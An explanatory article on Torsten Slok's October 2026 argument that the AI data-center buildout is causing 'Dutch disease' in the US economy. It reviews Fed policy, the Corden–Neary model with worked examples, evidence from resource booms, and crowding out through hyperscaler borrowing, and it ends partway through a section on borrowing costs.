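# Torsten Slok's claim that the AI boom is causing Dutch disease in the US economy

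## What did Torsten Slok say about the AI boom?

On October 9, 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, published a short note arguing that the artificial intelligence (AI) boom is hurting other parts of the US economy. According to Slok, the companies building data centers are taking up capital, electricity and workers, and high interest rates do not slow them down as they do housing and car sales, where many customers borrow to buy. Slok called this a form of "Dutch disease", the economists' term for a boom in one sector causing other industries, classically manufacturing, to shrink.

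Slok has often written about what data centers add to the economy. In his October note, he argues that they also hurt other parts of it. If he is right, some of the new activity in AI replaces activity elsewhere, and high interest rates do the most harm to industries that did little to cause the inflation.

### The US economy in October 2026

The AI buildout is the construction of data centers and the purchase of the chips, servers and power equipment that AI needs. Much of the money comes from the hyperscalers, a few very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. The buildout counts as capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment. According to Richard de Chazal of the investment bank William Blair, those four companies spent $376 billion on capex of all kinds in 2025, or 28% of the total for the large companies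 in the S&P 500 stock index. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) expects the buildout to rank among the largest peacetime investment expansions in American history. He estimates that it has so far raised US output by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported.

The Federal Reserve (Fed) is the US central bank. It aims for high employment and 2% annual inflation, and its main tool is the policy rate, the interest rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. When the Fed raises that rate, mortgages, car loans and business loans tend to cost more, so people and companies borrow and spend less, and prices rise more slowly. On September 16, 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) voted 12–0 to raise the policy rate. The increase was the first in three years, according to CBS News's *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady even as inflation remains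 high* (2026), and put the rate at 3.75% to 4%. On October 28, the Fed voted 10–2 to leave it there, according to Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026).

Inflation was well above the goal. Consumer prices in August were 3.4% higher than a year earlier. The September figure, released five days after Slok's note, was 3.7%, and CBS News tied the rise to energy in *September CPI report shows inflation accelerated to 3.7% as energy costs soared* (2026). Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was 2.6%, according to Solberg (2026) in *September CPI Report Shows Inflation at a 3.7% Annual Rate*.

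Unemployment was low in September 2026, at 4.2% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Unemployment rate little changed at 4.2 percent in September 2026*, 2026). But hiring was weak, with employers adding 29,000 jobs that month (CBS News, *Employers across the U.S. added 29,000 jobs in September, short of forecasts*, 2026).

The low unemployment rate matters for Slok's claim. Furman points out that the extra demand from AI reached an economy already at what the Fed considers full employment. With few people out of work, a data-center builder who needs electricians has to hire many of them away from other employers. In a slump, the builder could hire unemployed electricians, and other employers would lose much less.

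### The argument, step by step

Slok titled the note *AI's Insensitivity to Interest Rates Is a Problem for the Fed*. In a one-sentence summary, Apollo blames a "rate-insensitive boom", meaning one that continues regardless of borrowing costs, for draining capital, power and labor from "vulnerable sectors like housing and autos". The financial news site Stocktwits reported the reasoning behind that claim the next day in *AI Boom Is Triggering 'Dutch Disease' In The US Economy*.

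According to Stocktwits, Slok wrote that the AI boom is absorbing capital, electricity and workers so fast that other parts of the economy could struggle to compete for them. He emphasized capital and electricity, where he sees especially strong demand.

Higher interest rates normally reduce investment and spending. Slok sees that happening in housing and autos but not in AI, where the hyperscalers keep spending heavily because they are racing each other to expand. He had made the same point more bluntly on May 27, in *Fed Fighting FOMO* (2026): "It doesn’t matter what the Fed does." He attributed the hyperscalers' behavior to FOMO, the fear of missing out.

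According to Stocktwits, Slok noted that analysts' consensus estimates of AI capital spending in 2027 have continued to rise. He took this to mean that investors expect no slowdown next year.

The Fed sets one policy rate for the whole economy. Suppose AI companies add $10 billion (an invented figure) to total spending and the Fed wants to keep the total unchanged. If AI companies ignore higher rates, borrowers who do respond have to cut their spending by the full $10 billion. Slok similarly concluded, according to Stocktwits, that if AI spending keeps supporting the economy and adding to inflation, housing and autos may keep weakening while AI stays strong, and interest rates may stay higher for longer. He thought this even more likely because the One Big Beautiful Bill, the 2025 tax and spending law, is also stimulating demand.

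Only the step about forecasts rests on a measurement that Stocktwits mentions, and that measurement supports less than the argument needs. Rising forecasts show that analysts expect hyperscalers to spend more in 2027 even though borrowing has become more expensive. But borrowing costs could still be holding spending back, with enthusiasm for AI outweighing their effect. The forecasts also don't measure whether any home builder or carmaker has lost a loan, a power connection or a worker to a data center. That part of the note is an assertion that may well be true, but the evidence for it would have to come from the markets for credit, electricity and labor.

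The accounts of Slok's argument also differ on what is hurting housing and autos. In Apollo's summary, AI drains resources from them, while in Stocktwits' account, high interest rates put pressure on them. A builder who cannot find electricians has a different problem from one whose buyers cannot afford a mortgage. High rates would cause the second problem with or without AI, so in Stocktwits' account AI is to blame only to the extent that it is the reason rates are high.

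The AI boom is probably one of several reasons inflation rose over the past year. In the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September, Fed economists attributed most of the rise to past tariff increases, geopolitical tensions that had pushed up energy and input costs, and higher prices for technology goods associated with the AI buildout.

Furman, who simulated the buildout in the Fed's own model of the economy, describes much the same mechanism as Slok, in which extra demand from AI leads the Fed to keep rates higher, and this hurts housing. Horwich (2026) writes in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an explainer from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that data-center investment pushes rates up but lower housing investment is offsetting this for now. That agrees with Slok's view that housing suffers, but it fits less well with his worry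 that rates will have to stay high, because weak housing is already removing some of the demand that the Fed would otherwise restrain with higher rates.

A month before Slok wrote, Austan Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, gave some evidence for the more direct version, in which AI takes workers and equipment from other sectors. He told Fortune (2026) that data centers were "largely shoving other parts of the economy down". Businesses in his district had described scaling back their plans because construction workers cost too much and heating and cooling equipment was impossible to get. These are anecdotes from one region, and Goolsbee did not quantify them. Slok's note is about both a shift of resources from one sector to another and an overheating of the whole economy. Goolsbee distinguished between the two, and thought that the first was happening and the second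 was not far off.

### Slok and Apollo

Slok is a partner and the chief economist at Apollo, which he joined in 2020. Before that he spent 15 years on the "sell side", the banks and brokers that sell securities and research to investors, and earlier he worked at the OECD and the International Monetary Fund, according to the biography in Kotlikoff's *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI* (2026). He studied at the University of Copenhagen and at Princeton. The October note appeared in *The Daily Spark*, his near-daily newsletter, which usually presents a chart with a few sentences or paragraphs of comment. The note is an experienced forecaster's quick reading of the data rather than a research paper.

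Apollo is an investment firm that offers credit, equity and real asset strategies to institutions and to wealthy individuals and their advisers. It specializes in private markets, where loans and company stakes do not trade on public exchanges. Apollo states in its standard disclaimer that the opinions in such notes do not necessarily reflect its own, but its business gives it a reason to care how people see both AI infrastructure and interest rates.

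His firm's interest in infrastructure is easiest to see in *AI and Financial Stability* (2026), a paper Slok gave at a European Central Bank forum in June. He told the central bankers that pension funds and insurers are steadier owners of data centers than banks that depend on short-term deposits. He argued that private data-center loans are often guaranteed by large technology companies and backed by land and chips as collateral. He also suggested that supervisors, some of whom had been worrying about private markets, should examine public markets at least as closely. All of this may be correct, but his firm sells private credit and would like supervisors to believe it.

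High interest rates help sellers of credit because new loans and bonds pay more. Slok (2026) made that case to investors in "Higher for Longer Makes High-Quality Credit More Attractive", published in *The Daily Spark* on November 20. He wrote that high-grade corporate bonds yielded around 6%, compared with an expected earnings yield of about 4.5% on the S&P 500, so the safer asset paid better.

But high rates also damage loans that lenders have already made. Four days later Slok warned of distress among software companies, whose loans had come to yield more than 13% and which at their peak had made up over 30% of the value of private-equity buyouts. Apollo's interests are therefore mixed, and arguing that the AI boom harms home buyers does little to promote data centers. Of the claims in the October note, the prediction that rates will stay high is the most closely tied to what the firm sells.

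### The note among Slok's other statements

Slok had made most of the October argument more than four months earlier, in *Fed Fighting FOMO*. There he contrasted housing and autos with data centers, pointed to the rising capex forecasts for 2027, cited the One Big Beautiful Bill and concluded that rates could keep rising. He did not mention Dutch disease or any shortage of electricity or workers. In October he added the claim that AI takes real resources away from other industries. The reported note offers the least evidence for this part of the argument.

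The June paper for the central bankers comes closer to the new claim. In it, Slok wrote that AI capex was raising demand for energy, construction materials and specialized labor, but he treated this as a cause of inflation, not as a loss to other employers. He also thought the hyperscalers' heavy borrowing was helping to push up bond yields. Overall, he expected a gradual and broadly positive transition with manageable risks.

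That same month, in Apollo's mid-year outlook, *Market Insight* (2026), Slok described an "industrial renaissance" that was reshaping manufacturing. This fits poorly with his later diagnosis, since Dutch disease in the classic case shrinks manufacturing. Both claims can hold if the renaissance consists largely of factories that supply the AI buildout, but then manufacturing includes both winners and losers.

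Slok has also been less certain about interest rates than the October note might suggest. On August 29, in *Think Six Months Ahead* (2026), he saw a growing risk that long-term rates would be much lower within six months, possibly because AI would succeed so well that it drove prices down. The two notes give very different impressions, but they do not strictly contradict each other, because long-term rates can fall while the Fed keeps its policy rate high, and because the August forecast depended on what AI would do in early 2027. By early November, in *The Daily Spark*, Slok was citing a model in which the Fed would have to raise its policy rate to 6.75% by the end of 2027.

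Despite this, Slok was not pessimistic about AI. On November 19 he credited AI investment with about 65% of US economic growth over the previous three quarters, but noted that the figure did not subtract imports. That omission is large, since Furman found that most of the investment is imported.

A few days later he appeared on the podcast of Laurence Kotlikoff, an economist at Boston University, who found him cautiously optimistic and more hopeful than he was himself. By Kotlikoff's summary, AI is on track to make up more than half of US net domestic investment by 2028 and two thirds by 2030. Slok accepted that AI would need to deliver major productivity gains to justify the money already spent, and saw no sign so far of an effect on economy-wide productivity or employment. If that is right, the costs described in his October note are falling on other industries before the gains that might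 offset them have appeared in the data.

By then, people beyond Apollo's readers were discussing the question. On November 5, the economist Ignazio Angeloni (2026) warned in *How the AI Boom Could Trigger a New Dutch Disease* that the technology sector's debt-fuelled expansion could squeeze investment in the rest of the US economy. The same day, the public radio program Here and Now asked in NPR's *Is the U.S. economy suffering from 'Dutch disease'?* (2026) whether a booming technology sector might be masking weakness elsewhere.

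## What is Dutch disease, and how does it work?

Dutch disease is named after what happened in the Netherlands after 1959, when drillers found Europe's largest natural gas field near Slochteren, in the northern province of Groningen. Production started in 1963 and peaked in 1976. Gas exports brought in foreign currency, and exchanging it for guilders, then the Dutch currency, pushed up the guilder's value, which hurt other Dutch exporters. A machine maker that paid wages in guilders but competed with German firms could raise its prices in marks and lose customers, or keep them the same and lose profit.

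*Booming Sector and Dutch Disease Economics* (Corden, 1984) traces the term to an article in The Economist of November 26, 1977. In a later passage quoted on the economics website Econlib, the magazine recalled noticing a contrast between "external health and internal ailments". Dutch exports had soared, but unemployment had risen from 1.1% in 1970 to 5.1% in 1977, and companies were investing much less. The magazine mainly blamed the strong guilder. It also pointed out that gas extraction uses a lot of equipment for each worker, so a gas boom creates few jobs for people who lose theirs elsewhere.

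The Netherlands is a less clear example of Dutch disease than the name suggests. Unemployment rose in many rich countries after the 1973 oil shock, including countries with no gas. *The Dutch Disease* (2006), an essay on the lessons of Norway's experience, describes a marked fall in total Dutch exports relative to national output during the 1960s and widespread fears for manufacturing, but concludes that the problem was short-lived. Corden mentioned the possibility that the real Dutch disease was the government's use of gas revenue to fund social services that the country could not afford for long and that politicians found hard to cut.

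Similar episodes occurred long before the term "Dutch disease" existed. In 1859, the economist John Elliott Cairnes recognized that the gold rushes of that decade had hurt some other Australian industries. Historians have described similar harm to Spanish industry in the sixteenth century, when treasure arrived from the Americas. The IMF explainer *Dutch Disease* gives the more recent example of Colombia in the late 1970s, where coffee boomed after frost destroyed Brazil's crop.

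### Three sectors and two effects

Corden and Neary (1982), in *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy*, turned these episodes into a general model. They divided the economy into three sectors:

- The booming sector, which they called energy.
- The other tradable sector, which they called manufacturing. It competes with foreign producers. In some countries it would consist largely of farming.
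- The non-tradable sector, which they called services. It sells only at home.

These sectors differ mainly in how their prices are set. Energy and manufactured goods sell at world prices, which the country is too small to influence, while the price of services depends on supply and demand at home. If costs rise, a restaurant can charge more because its customers cannot eat in another country instead, but a manufacturer that charged more than the world price would sell nothing.

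In the simplest version of the model, workers can move freely among the three sectors and earn the same wage in each, while equipment stays in its own sector. Everyone who wants a job at the going wage has one, and the country's total spending equals its total income.

Corden and Neary mostly considered booms caused by a technical improvement that lets energy workers produce more. A discovery of new resources or a rise in the world price of the sector's exports can also cause a boom. The boom affects the rest of the economy in two ways.

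The resource movement effect starts in the labor market. Energy workers now produce more, so energy companies offer higher wages to hire more of them. Workers leave manufacturing and services for these jobs. Manufacturing output falls because factories have fewer workers, even if the price of services doesn't change.

The spending effect starts with the income from the boom. Energy companies' owners and workers spend some of it, and so does the government if it taxes them. When they buy more manufactured goods, the country can import those goods at the world price. But it cannot import haircuts or apartments, so extra spending on these raises the prices of both. Service businesses can then afford to pay workers more, which raises wages again and draws still more people out of manufacturing.

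This rise in the price of services relative to tradable goods is a real appreciation, or a rise in the real exchange rate. World markets set the prices of tradable goods, so when services become more expensive, the country's overall prices rise relative to foreign prices. In the Netherlands this happened through a stronger guilder, but in a country with a fixed exchange rate it would happen through rising domestic wages and prices. The resource movement effect adds to the appreciation, because services become scarcer when their workers leave for the energy sector.

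Corden and Neary saw the strong currency more as a symptom than as the cause of manufacturing's decline, though people often blame it. In their account, the country has become richer and wants more services, and the change in relative prices draws workers into producing them. A government that held the currency down would still face the extra demand for workers in energy and services.

### An example with 100 workers

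Some invented numbers make it easier to follow both effects. Suppose a country has 100 workers, and that the number each sector wants to hire depends on the wage, *w*, measured in manufactured goods:

- Energy wants 20 − 10*w* workers.
- Manufacturing wants 60 − 20*w*.
- Services want 70 − 20*w*.

Together they want 150 − 50*w*, which equals 100 when the wage is 1. Energy then employs 10 people, manufacturing 40 and services 50.

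Now a new technique lets energy companies use ten more workers at any given wage, so they want 30 − 10*w*. At the old wage, employers would want 110 workers, but there are only 100, so the wage rises to 1.2, where employers want exactly 100. Energy companies gain eight workers, four from each of the other sectors, rather than ten, because the higher wage also reduces the number they want to hire.

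Next, people spend their new income, and service firms want to hire five more workers at any given wage. The wage rises to 1.3, and service firms replace three of the workers they had lost, hiring two from manufacturing and one from energy.

| | Wage | Energy | Manufacturing | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 1.0 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| After energy hires more workers | 1.2 | 18 | 36 | 46 |
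| After people spend the new income | 1.3 | 17 | 34 | 49 |

Manufacturing has lost six workers. Corden and Neary called the loss of the first four "direct de-industrialisation", because those workers left as energy expanded. They called the loss of the other two "indirect de-industrialisation", because it came through the higher price of services.

Services lose workers in one step and gain them in the other, so they can end up larger or smaller than before. In this example they end up with one fewer worker than before. They would have grown if spending had added more than about 6.7 to their demand, instead of five. If it had added ten, the wage would have reached 1.4, and services would have ended with 52 workers and manufacturing with only 32. Manufacturing does worse the more people spend, because both effects raise the wage and manufacturers can't raise their prices to cover it.

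Factory owners therefore lose. Workers may gain or lose, depending on how much of their income they spend on services. In the original example, services employ slightly fewer people than before, which happens only if the wage has risen by more than the price of services, so workers gain. If services had grown to 52 workers, the price of services would have risen by more than the wage, and someone who spent most of their pay on rent and restaurants might have been worse off.

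In this model, the boom is good for the country as a whole. Corden and Neary assumed that markets work well and everyone has a job, and under those conditions a technical improvement must raise the country's potential income. The winners could compensate the factory owners and still be better off, although nothing in the model requires them to.

"De-industrialisation" also has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. Corden and Neary used "decline" to mean that a sector is smaller than it would have been without the boom. Manufacturing can decline in this sense while still growing, and it can also shrink for unrelated reasons, as it did in Britain before North Sea oil. To show that a boom has caused Dutch disease, economists must therefore estimate what would have happened without it, which is much harder than measuring factory output.

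### When the predictions change

Small changes to the assumptions can weaken or even reverse these results.

If the booming sector needs hardly any local workers, as with an offshore gas platform run by specialists, there is almost no resource movement effect, and nearly all the damage to manufacturing comes through spending. In the example, if energy needed no extra workers but spending still raised services' demand for workers by five, the wage would rise to only 1.1. Manufacturing would lose two workers instead of six, and services would gain three. Corden and Neary thought Britain's oil boom was close to this case.

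Unemployment has a similar result. If ten more people had been looking for work because wages were stuck too high, the energy sector could have hired them, leaving only the spending effect.

The effects also depend on who owns the booming sector. If foreigners pay for the expansion, they may take the profits home and spend them there. That weakens the spending effect, but the sector still competes for local workers.

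If machines can move between manufacturing and services, manufacturing can even grow when energy hires workers away. Suppose manufacturing uses three machines per worker and services use one. In the example, the 40 factory workers and 50 service workers would have 170 machines between them. When energy hires eight of these people, the remaining 82 can keep all 170 machines in use only if 44 work in manufacturing and 38 in services. Manufacturing grows because services depend more on labor, so losing workers hurts them more, and some of their machines and remaining workers move into factories. The spending effect still works against manufacturing, so the final result could go either way. If manufacturing used fewer machines per worker than services, both effects would shrink it.

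When Corden and Neary also let machines move among all three sectors, they found only "a weak presumption" that manufacturing would shrink. They could be sure it would shrink only if manufacturing ranked between the other two sectors in machines per worker.

Corden later considered what happens when capital can cross borders. Investors move money from manufacturing, where profits have fallen, to sectors where profits have risen. This makes manufacturing shrink more, but the investors who remain lose less. If foreign investors supplied unlimited capital at a fixed return, service businesses could expand without charging more, and there might be no real appreciation. Immigration can also help by replacing some of the workers who left the factories. But immigrants spend money on local services too, so Corden expected some of the decline to remain.

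The model does not include money, so it has no central bank to set interest rates. *Searching for a New Theory of Dutch disease after Corden and Neary*, a later critique, objects to this and to the apparent exclusion of large economies. Size matters because the argument depends on fixed world prices. If a country's factories supply enough of the world market to influence prices, they can pass some of their higher costs on to foreign customers. Corden and Neary accepted that manufacturing need not shrink in that case.

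They thought the model applied equally well outside gas and oil, in Ireland, Japan and Switzerland, where technologically advanced industries had displaced older ones.

### Why an efficient shift might do lasting harm

Calling this a disease may seem odd if the country as a whole gets richer. A country with gas could reasonably produce gas, import machinery and go back to making machinery when the gas runs out. In *The 'Dutch disease'* (1984), Sweder van Wijnbergen explained why governments in countries such as Egypt, Mexico and Indonesia were reluctant to take this approach.

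Van Wijnbergen's explanation was learning by doing, the idea that companies become more productive by gaining experience. Economists had long observed that technology improved faster in tradable industries than in sheltered ones. If that progress comes from experience, a country that makes fewer goods now will be worse at making them later. Van Wijnbergen also noted that the countries that had developed most successfully since the Second World War had all strongly promoted their tradable industries.

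Suppose that productivity in manufacturing grows by 2% a year when the sector has 40 workers, and that the growth rate is proportional to the number of workers. With 34 workers, it grows by 1.7% a year. After 20 years at that rate, productivity is about 6% lower than it would have been without the boom. If the gas then runs out and all the workers return, productivity will grow by 2% a year again, but the gap of about 6% will remain.

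A manufacturer that foresaw all this still might not keep its workers, because much of what one company learns also benefits others, for example when employees change jobs or competitors copy a technique. The company pays the higher wages alone but gets only a small part of the benefit. So even when each company's decision to cut jobs is sensible, the country can lose more experience than it should. This is the main difference from Corden and Neary's model, where markets work well and the shift out of manufacturing does no such damage.

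Krugman (1987), in *The narrow moving band, the Dutch disease, and the competitive consequences*, reached a similar conclusion using a theory of trade in which larger industries have lower costs. But Torvik (2001), in *Learning by doing and the Dutch disease*, showed how much van Wijnbergen's and Krugman's results depend on their assumption that only the tradable sector learns. Under that assumption, anything that shrinks the tradable sector must slow learning.

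Torvik doubted that this was true everywhere. When he wrote, Norway's main exports apart from oil and gas were fish and metals. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, import restrictions sheltered manufacturing so heavily that it behaved like a non-tradable sector. It is far from obvious that people there learned more from growing crops for export than from running factories for the home market.

In Torvik's own model, both sectors learn and some of the knowledge spreads between them, so productivity can rise or fall after a boom. The real exchange rate rises at first, as in the older models, but it can later fall below its level before the boom. This happens because services gain workers and so become more productive, which gradually makes them cheaper relative to manufactured goods.

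So the case for lasting harm depends on whether a country learns more from the shrinking industries than from the growing ones. Answering that requires looking at the particular industries, not just at whether they are tradable.

### What happened in real resource booms

*The Implications of Natural Resource Exports for Non-Resource Trade* (Harding and Venables, 2015) provides the best cross-country evidence that resource booms displace other exports. It uses 1970–2006 data on 41 net exporters of fuels, metals and ores. Harding and Venables followed each country over time so that they wouldn't mistake permanent differences between, say, Norway and Nigeria for the effects of oil. They also adjusted for the size of each economy and conditions in foreign markets.

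A country that earns an extra dollar from oil can import more, export less of something else, or save the money abroad. Harding and Venables estimated that, on average, other exports fell by 74 cents and imports rose by 23 cents, leaving about 3 cents saved. The estimate for exports is fairly imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval from 41 cents to $1.08. The interval for imports runs from a fall of 2 cents to a rise of 48 cents, so imports may not have changed.

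Manufacturing exports fell the most, by 46 cents for each dollar of resource exports, compared with 17 cents for services and 6 cents for food and agriculture. Within manufacturing, industries whose products are cheap to transport did worst, as one would expect if the problem is foreign competition, since they face the most of it. Chemical exports grew, however, probably because oil and gas are important inputs for chemicals.

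Harding and Venables also tested whether the causation runs the other way, with countries turning to oil when their factories are already failing. They looked only at changes in resource exports that followed from world prices, which a single exporter can rarely control. In the 36 countries with suitable data, other exports fell by 71 cents, almost the same as before. The result was smaller when they compared countries' long-run averages instead of following each country over time, with other exports lower by 39 cents and imports higher by 42 cents.

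This is strong evidence that resource booms reduce other exports, but weaker evidence that they shrink other industries, because a factory that loses foreign customers may find new ones at home, where people have more money to spend. Harding and Venables also cited studies of the industries themselves. Beine and colleagues found that the rise in Canada's currency due to resource extraction had eliminated a significant number of manufacturing jobs there. Ismail found that manufacturing output in oil-exporting countries tended to fall when oil prices rose.

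In the United States, however, local manufacturing grew overall during oil and gas booms, even though local wages rose as Corden and Neary would have predicted. Allcott and Keniston (2018) found this in *Dutch Disease or Agglomeration?* by combining data on how much oil and gas lay under different parts of the country with detailed census records of manufacturers, then comparing places with a lot of oil and gas to places with little.

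The growth came from manufacturers that supplied the oil and gas industry, such as makers of drilling equipment, and from those that sold mostly to local customers, such as concrete plants. Concrete is so heavy that it is rarely shipped far, so in the model a concrete plant counts as part of the service sector. Manufacturers that competed in wider markets did contract.

These findings contradict the popular version of Dutch disease, in which a boom shrinks manufacturing. They fit much better with Corden and Neary, who warned that manufacturing in practice includes some businesses that do not face foreign competition, so its decline was "by no means inevitable". The suppliers' growth could easily hide the exporters' losses in figures for total manufacturing output.

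Unlike a country, a county also has no currency of its own to appreciate, and workers can move in from the next county without a visa. Harding and Venables pointed out that some of the local growth may have been activity that moved from other parts of the United States. If a machine shop moves from Ohio to an oil county in Texas, the county gains a manufacturer without adding one to the national total. So the county results may make resource booms look better for American manufacturing as a whole than they were.

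Norway offers evidence on whether Dutch disease does lasting harm. *Dutch Disease Dynamics Reconsidered* (Bjørnland, Thorsrud and Torvik, 2018) compares it with neighboring Sweden. Norway's output per person rose from 65% of Sweden's in 1969, when Norway discovered oil, to almost 150% in 2014. The share of Norwegians working in tradable industries fell faster than in Sweden, as theorists of Dutch disease would expect, but Norwegian productivity grew faster.

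Oil accounts for some of this directly, since it counts as part of Norway's output, but Bjørnland and colleagues argued that learning mattered too. Norwegian shipyard welders learned to build complicated deep-sea equipment, and other industries could use some of what they learned. Earlier models of learning by doing left this out because they treated oil as a gift from abroad that needed no workers. If workers in the booming sector also learn, drawing more people into it may speed up growth.

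To test this, Bjørnland and colleagues separated two kinds of oil boom in the Norwegian data. In one, companies expanded production or found new fields. In the other, the world oil price rose, which brought in money without necessarily giving anyone new experience. Productivity rose in nearly every Norwegian industry, including manufacturing, when oil activity increased, but they found no such benefit when only the price rose.

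This evidence comes from only one country, Norway, which worked hard to learn from its oil. Foreign companies dominated the early years of exploration, and the government required Norwegian participation. Bjørnland and colleagues expected less learning in places such as Angola and Venezuela, where oil companies typically bring in specialized services from abroad.

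## Is the AI buildout making capital scarcer for other borrowers?

Capital is one of the three resources that Slok thinks the AI boom is draining from the rest of the economy. A company that borrows heavily can leave less credit for other borrowers by bidding up interest rates, much as Corden and Neary's booming sector draws workers from other sectors by bidding up wages. Economists call this crowding out, usually when discussing government borrowing, but the reasoning applies to any large borrower.

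### How one borrower crowds out another

Suppose, with invented numbers, that savers lend $100 billion a year at an interest rate of 5%, and $4 billion more for each percentage point the rate rises. Home buyers, shops and factories want to borrow $100 billion at 5%, and $4 billion less for each extra point. Now AI companies want to borrow $16 billion, whatever the rate. The rate rises to 7%, where lending matches borrowing again. Savers then lend $108 billion, of which AI companies get $16 billion and the other borrowers get $92 billion, $8 billion less than before.

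How much the other borrowers lose depends on how savers respond to the interest rate. If savers lent $100 billion regardless of the rate, it would rise to 9% and the other borrowers would lose the full $16 billion. If foreigners were willing to lend any amount at 5%, the rate would stay there and the other borrowers would lose nothing.

In a slump, AI companies could borrow the same $16 billion without crowding anyone out. The unemployed people they hired would save some of their pay and spend the rest. That spending would become income for other people, who would also save some of it. Total saving would rise without needing higher interest rates, and the Fed would have little reason to raise them. Near full employment, the country can't produce much more, so when AI companies spend more, somebody else has to spend less.

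In *AI Versus Everything Else*, Krugman (2026) recalls that conservatives used fear of crowding out to justify government spending cuts after the 2008 financial crisis, when unemployment was high. He argues that government borrowing in such conditions often increases private investment, because companies are more willing to invest when the economy is stronger. He considers crowding out a legitimate concern in 2026 because unemployment is low and inflation is high.

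The financial newsletter ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS (2026), in *Big Tech Debt and UST Yields*, objects that there is no fixed pool of money, because banks create new deposits whenever they lend. This is true, but banks can't create workers, such as electricians, in the same way. If they finance more spending than the economy can meet, prices rise and the Fed is likely to raise rates. The newsletter accepts that investors' willingness to hold long-term bonds at a given price may be scarce.

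### Krugman's argument

Krugman made a broader claim than Slok's in an article published on October 6, three days before Slok's note. He argues that spending on data centers is crowding out investment in everything else, mainly by raising interest rates but also by using up scarce electricity and memory chips.

As evidence, Krugman cites the financier Steve Rattner's comparison of construction spending, which has shifted toward data centers and away from housing, offices and factories. But buildings are a small part of the cost of AI, so Krugman also looked at business investment in information-processing equipment and software. Since the beginning of 2023, this has risen as a share of the economy while all other investment has fallen.

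He then did the same calculation for the technology boom of the 1990s and found that other investment had risen along with technology. He attributes this mainly to heavy foreign investment in the United States at the time, which in effect paid for the boom. He sees no similar surge in foreign investment in the current data.

Krugman also argues that investors aren't necessarily moving money to where it is most useful, because tax breaks subsidize data centers and companies make expensive mistakes. Meta, for example, spent $80 billion on the "metaverse", a virtual world, before largely abandoning it.

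The two comparisons show that other investment fell while AI investment rose, but they can't show that one caused the other. The Fed raised rates sharply in 2022 and 2023 to fight post-pandemic inflation, which would have hurt housing even without an AI boom. The contrast with the 1990s is more useful because it shows that a technology boom can happen without a fall in other investment, though it compares only two booms.

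On September 27, in *Booms, Bombs and Bonds* (2026), Krugman called AI investment his best guess for why interest rates had jumped, but admitted to some doubts. A week later, in *Who Dropped the Bonds?* (2026), he was more confident. He considered AI investment the likely main cause and thought the evidence did not support blaming fears of a US default or runaway inflation. He thought the war with Iran, which began in late February, played a smaller role as a trigger that changed investors' expectations of the Fed.

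The rate on a standard 30-year mortgage was about 6% just before that war and almost 7.3% by early October. Krugman calculated that the difference adds $431 to the monthly payment on a $500,000 loan.

### How companies pay for the buildout

Through 2024, the largest technology companies paid for most of their capex with cash from their existing businesses, according to Chicago Booth (2026). This has become harder. Ma (2026) reports in *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case* that a handful of hyperscalers plan to spend about $800 billion in 2026 and may spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. By September, their capex was close to 100% of their operating cash flow, according to *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up* (Roytburg, 2026).

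The buildout would leave less money for other borrowers even if companies paid for all of it with their own cash. If Microsoft built fewer data centers, it could put the money into government bonds or pay it to shareholders, who would invest some of it elsewhere.

The five biggest hyperscalers issued an average of $28 billion of US corporate bonds a year from 2020 to 2024, and then $121 billion in 2025. For 2026, the Bank of England expects more than $305 billion, or about 8% of all investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider relatively safe) issued worldwide, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Counts that include other AI borrowers, such as chipmakers and data-center operators, are higher. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports an estimate of $599 billion and a Federal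 Reserve measure of more than $680 billion.

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimated the total bill by starting with a single campus for training AI. A campus that draws 200 megawatts, as much as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes, costs about $8.2 billion:

- $2.2 billion for the data center itself.
- $0.4 billion for power infrastructure.
- $5.6 billion for chips and other computing equipment.

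Announced and planned projects could add up to 200 gigawatts of US data center capacity between 2026 and 2032, at a cost of $8.2 trillion. Spread over eight years, that would be about 2.8% of US output a year, more than the 2.4% that Americans spent on railroads between 1865 and 1890. This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, since it assumes that developers build everything they have announced or planned. When Van Nieuwerburgh wrote, the country had about 50 gigawatts of data centers and another 36 under construction, and he warned that chip shortages could keep much of the remaining planned capacity from being built.

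He relied on a Morgan Stanley projection for the sources of the money. It put the investment needed for hyperscalers' computing at about $2.9 trillion over 2025–2028, with more than half coming from outside investors. About 60% of the total would be equity, meaning the owners' own money, and 40% would be debt. Private credit, which is lending by investment funds and similar firms rather than banks or the public bond market, would provide about $800 billion of the debt, corporate bonds $200 billion, and securities backed by data-center income $150 billion.

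Hyperscalers' bond issuance in 2025 and the Bank of England's estimate for 2026 add up to about $425 billion, more than twice what Morgan Stanley projected for four years. Some of that money may go to other purposes, but the public bond market, where hyperscalers compete directly with the government and other companies, is clearly supplying more of the funding than Morgan Stanley expected.

When private credit finances a data center, the tech company often leases it. Meta sold 80% of Hyperion, a data-center project worth about $30 billion, to the private credit firm Blue Owl. Their joint venture borrowed $27 billion in October 2025 and will rent the data center to Meta under five successive four-year leases, starting in 2029. Meta can leave when a lease ends, but if the property then sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta must pay the difference.

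Accounting rules let Meta keep these commitments off its balance sheet, which makes it look less indebted. But the venture pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Moody's estimate that hyperscalers have $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion are off their balance sheets.

Lenders have committed Hyperion's $27 billion regardless of whose accounts show it, so the accounting makes no difference to a home builder looking for a loan. The lease commitments, however, are promises to pay rent over many years, so adding them to the loans that finance the same buildings would count some of the money twice.

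### What other borrowers pay

A company that issues a bond pays the yield on a US government bond, or Treasury, of the same length, plus a spread to compensate investors for the extra risk. AI could raise either the Treasury yield or the spread.
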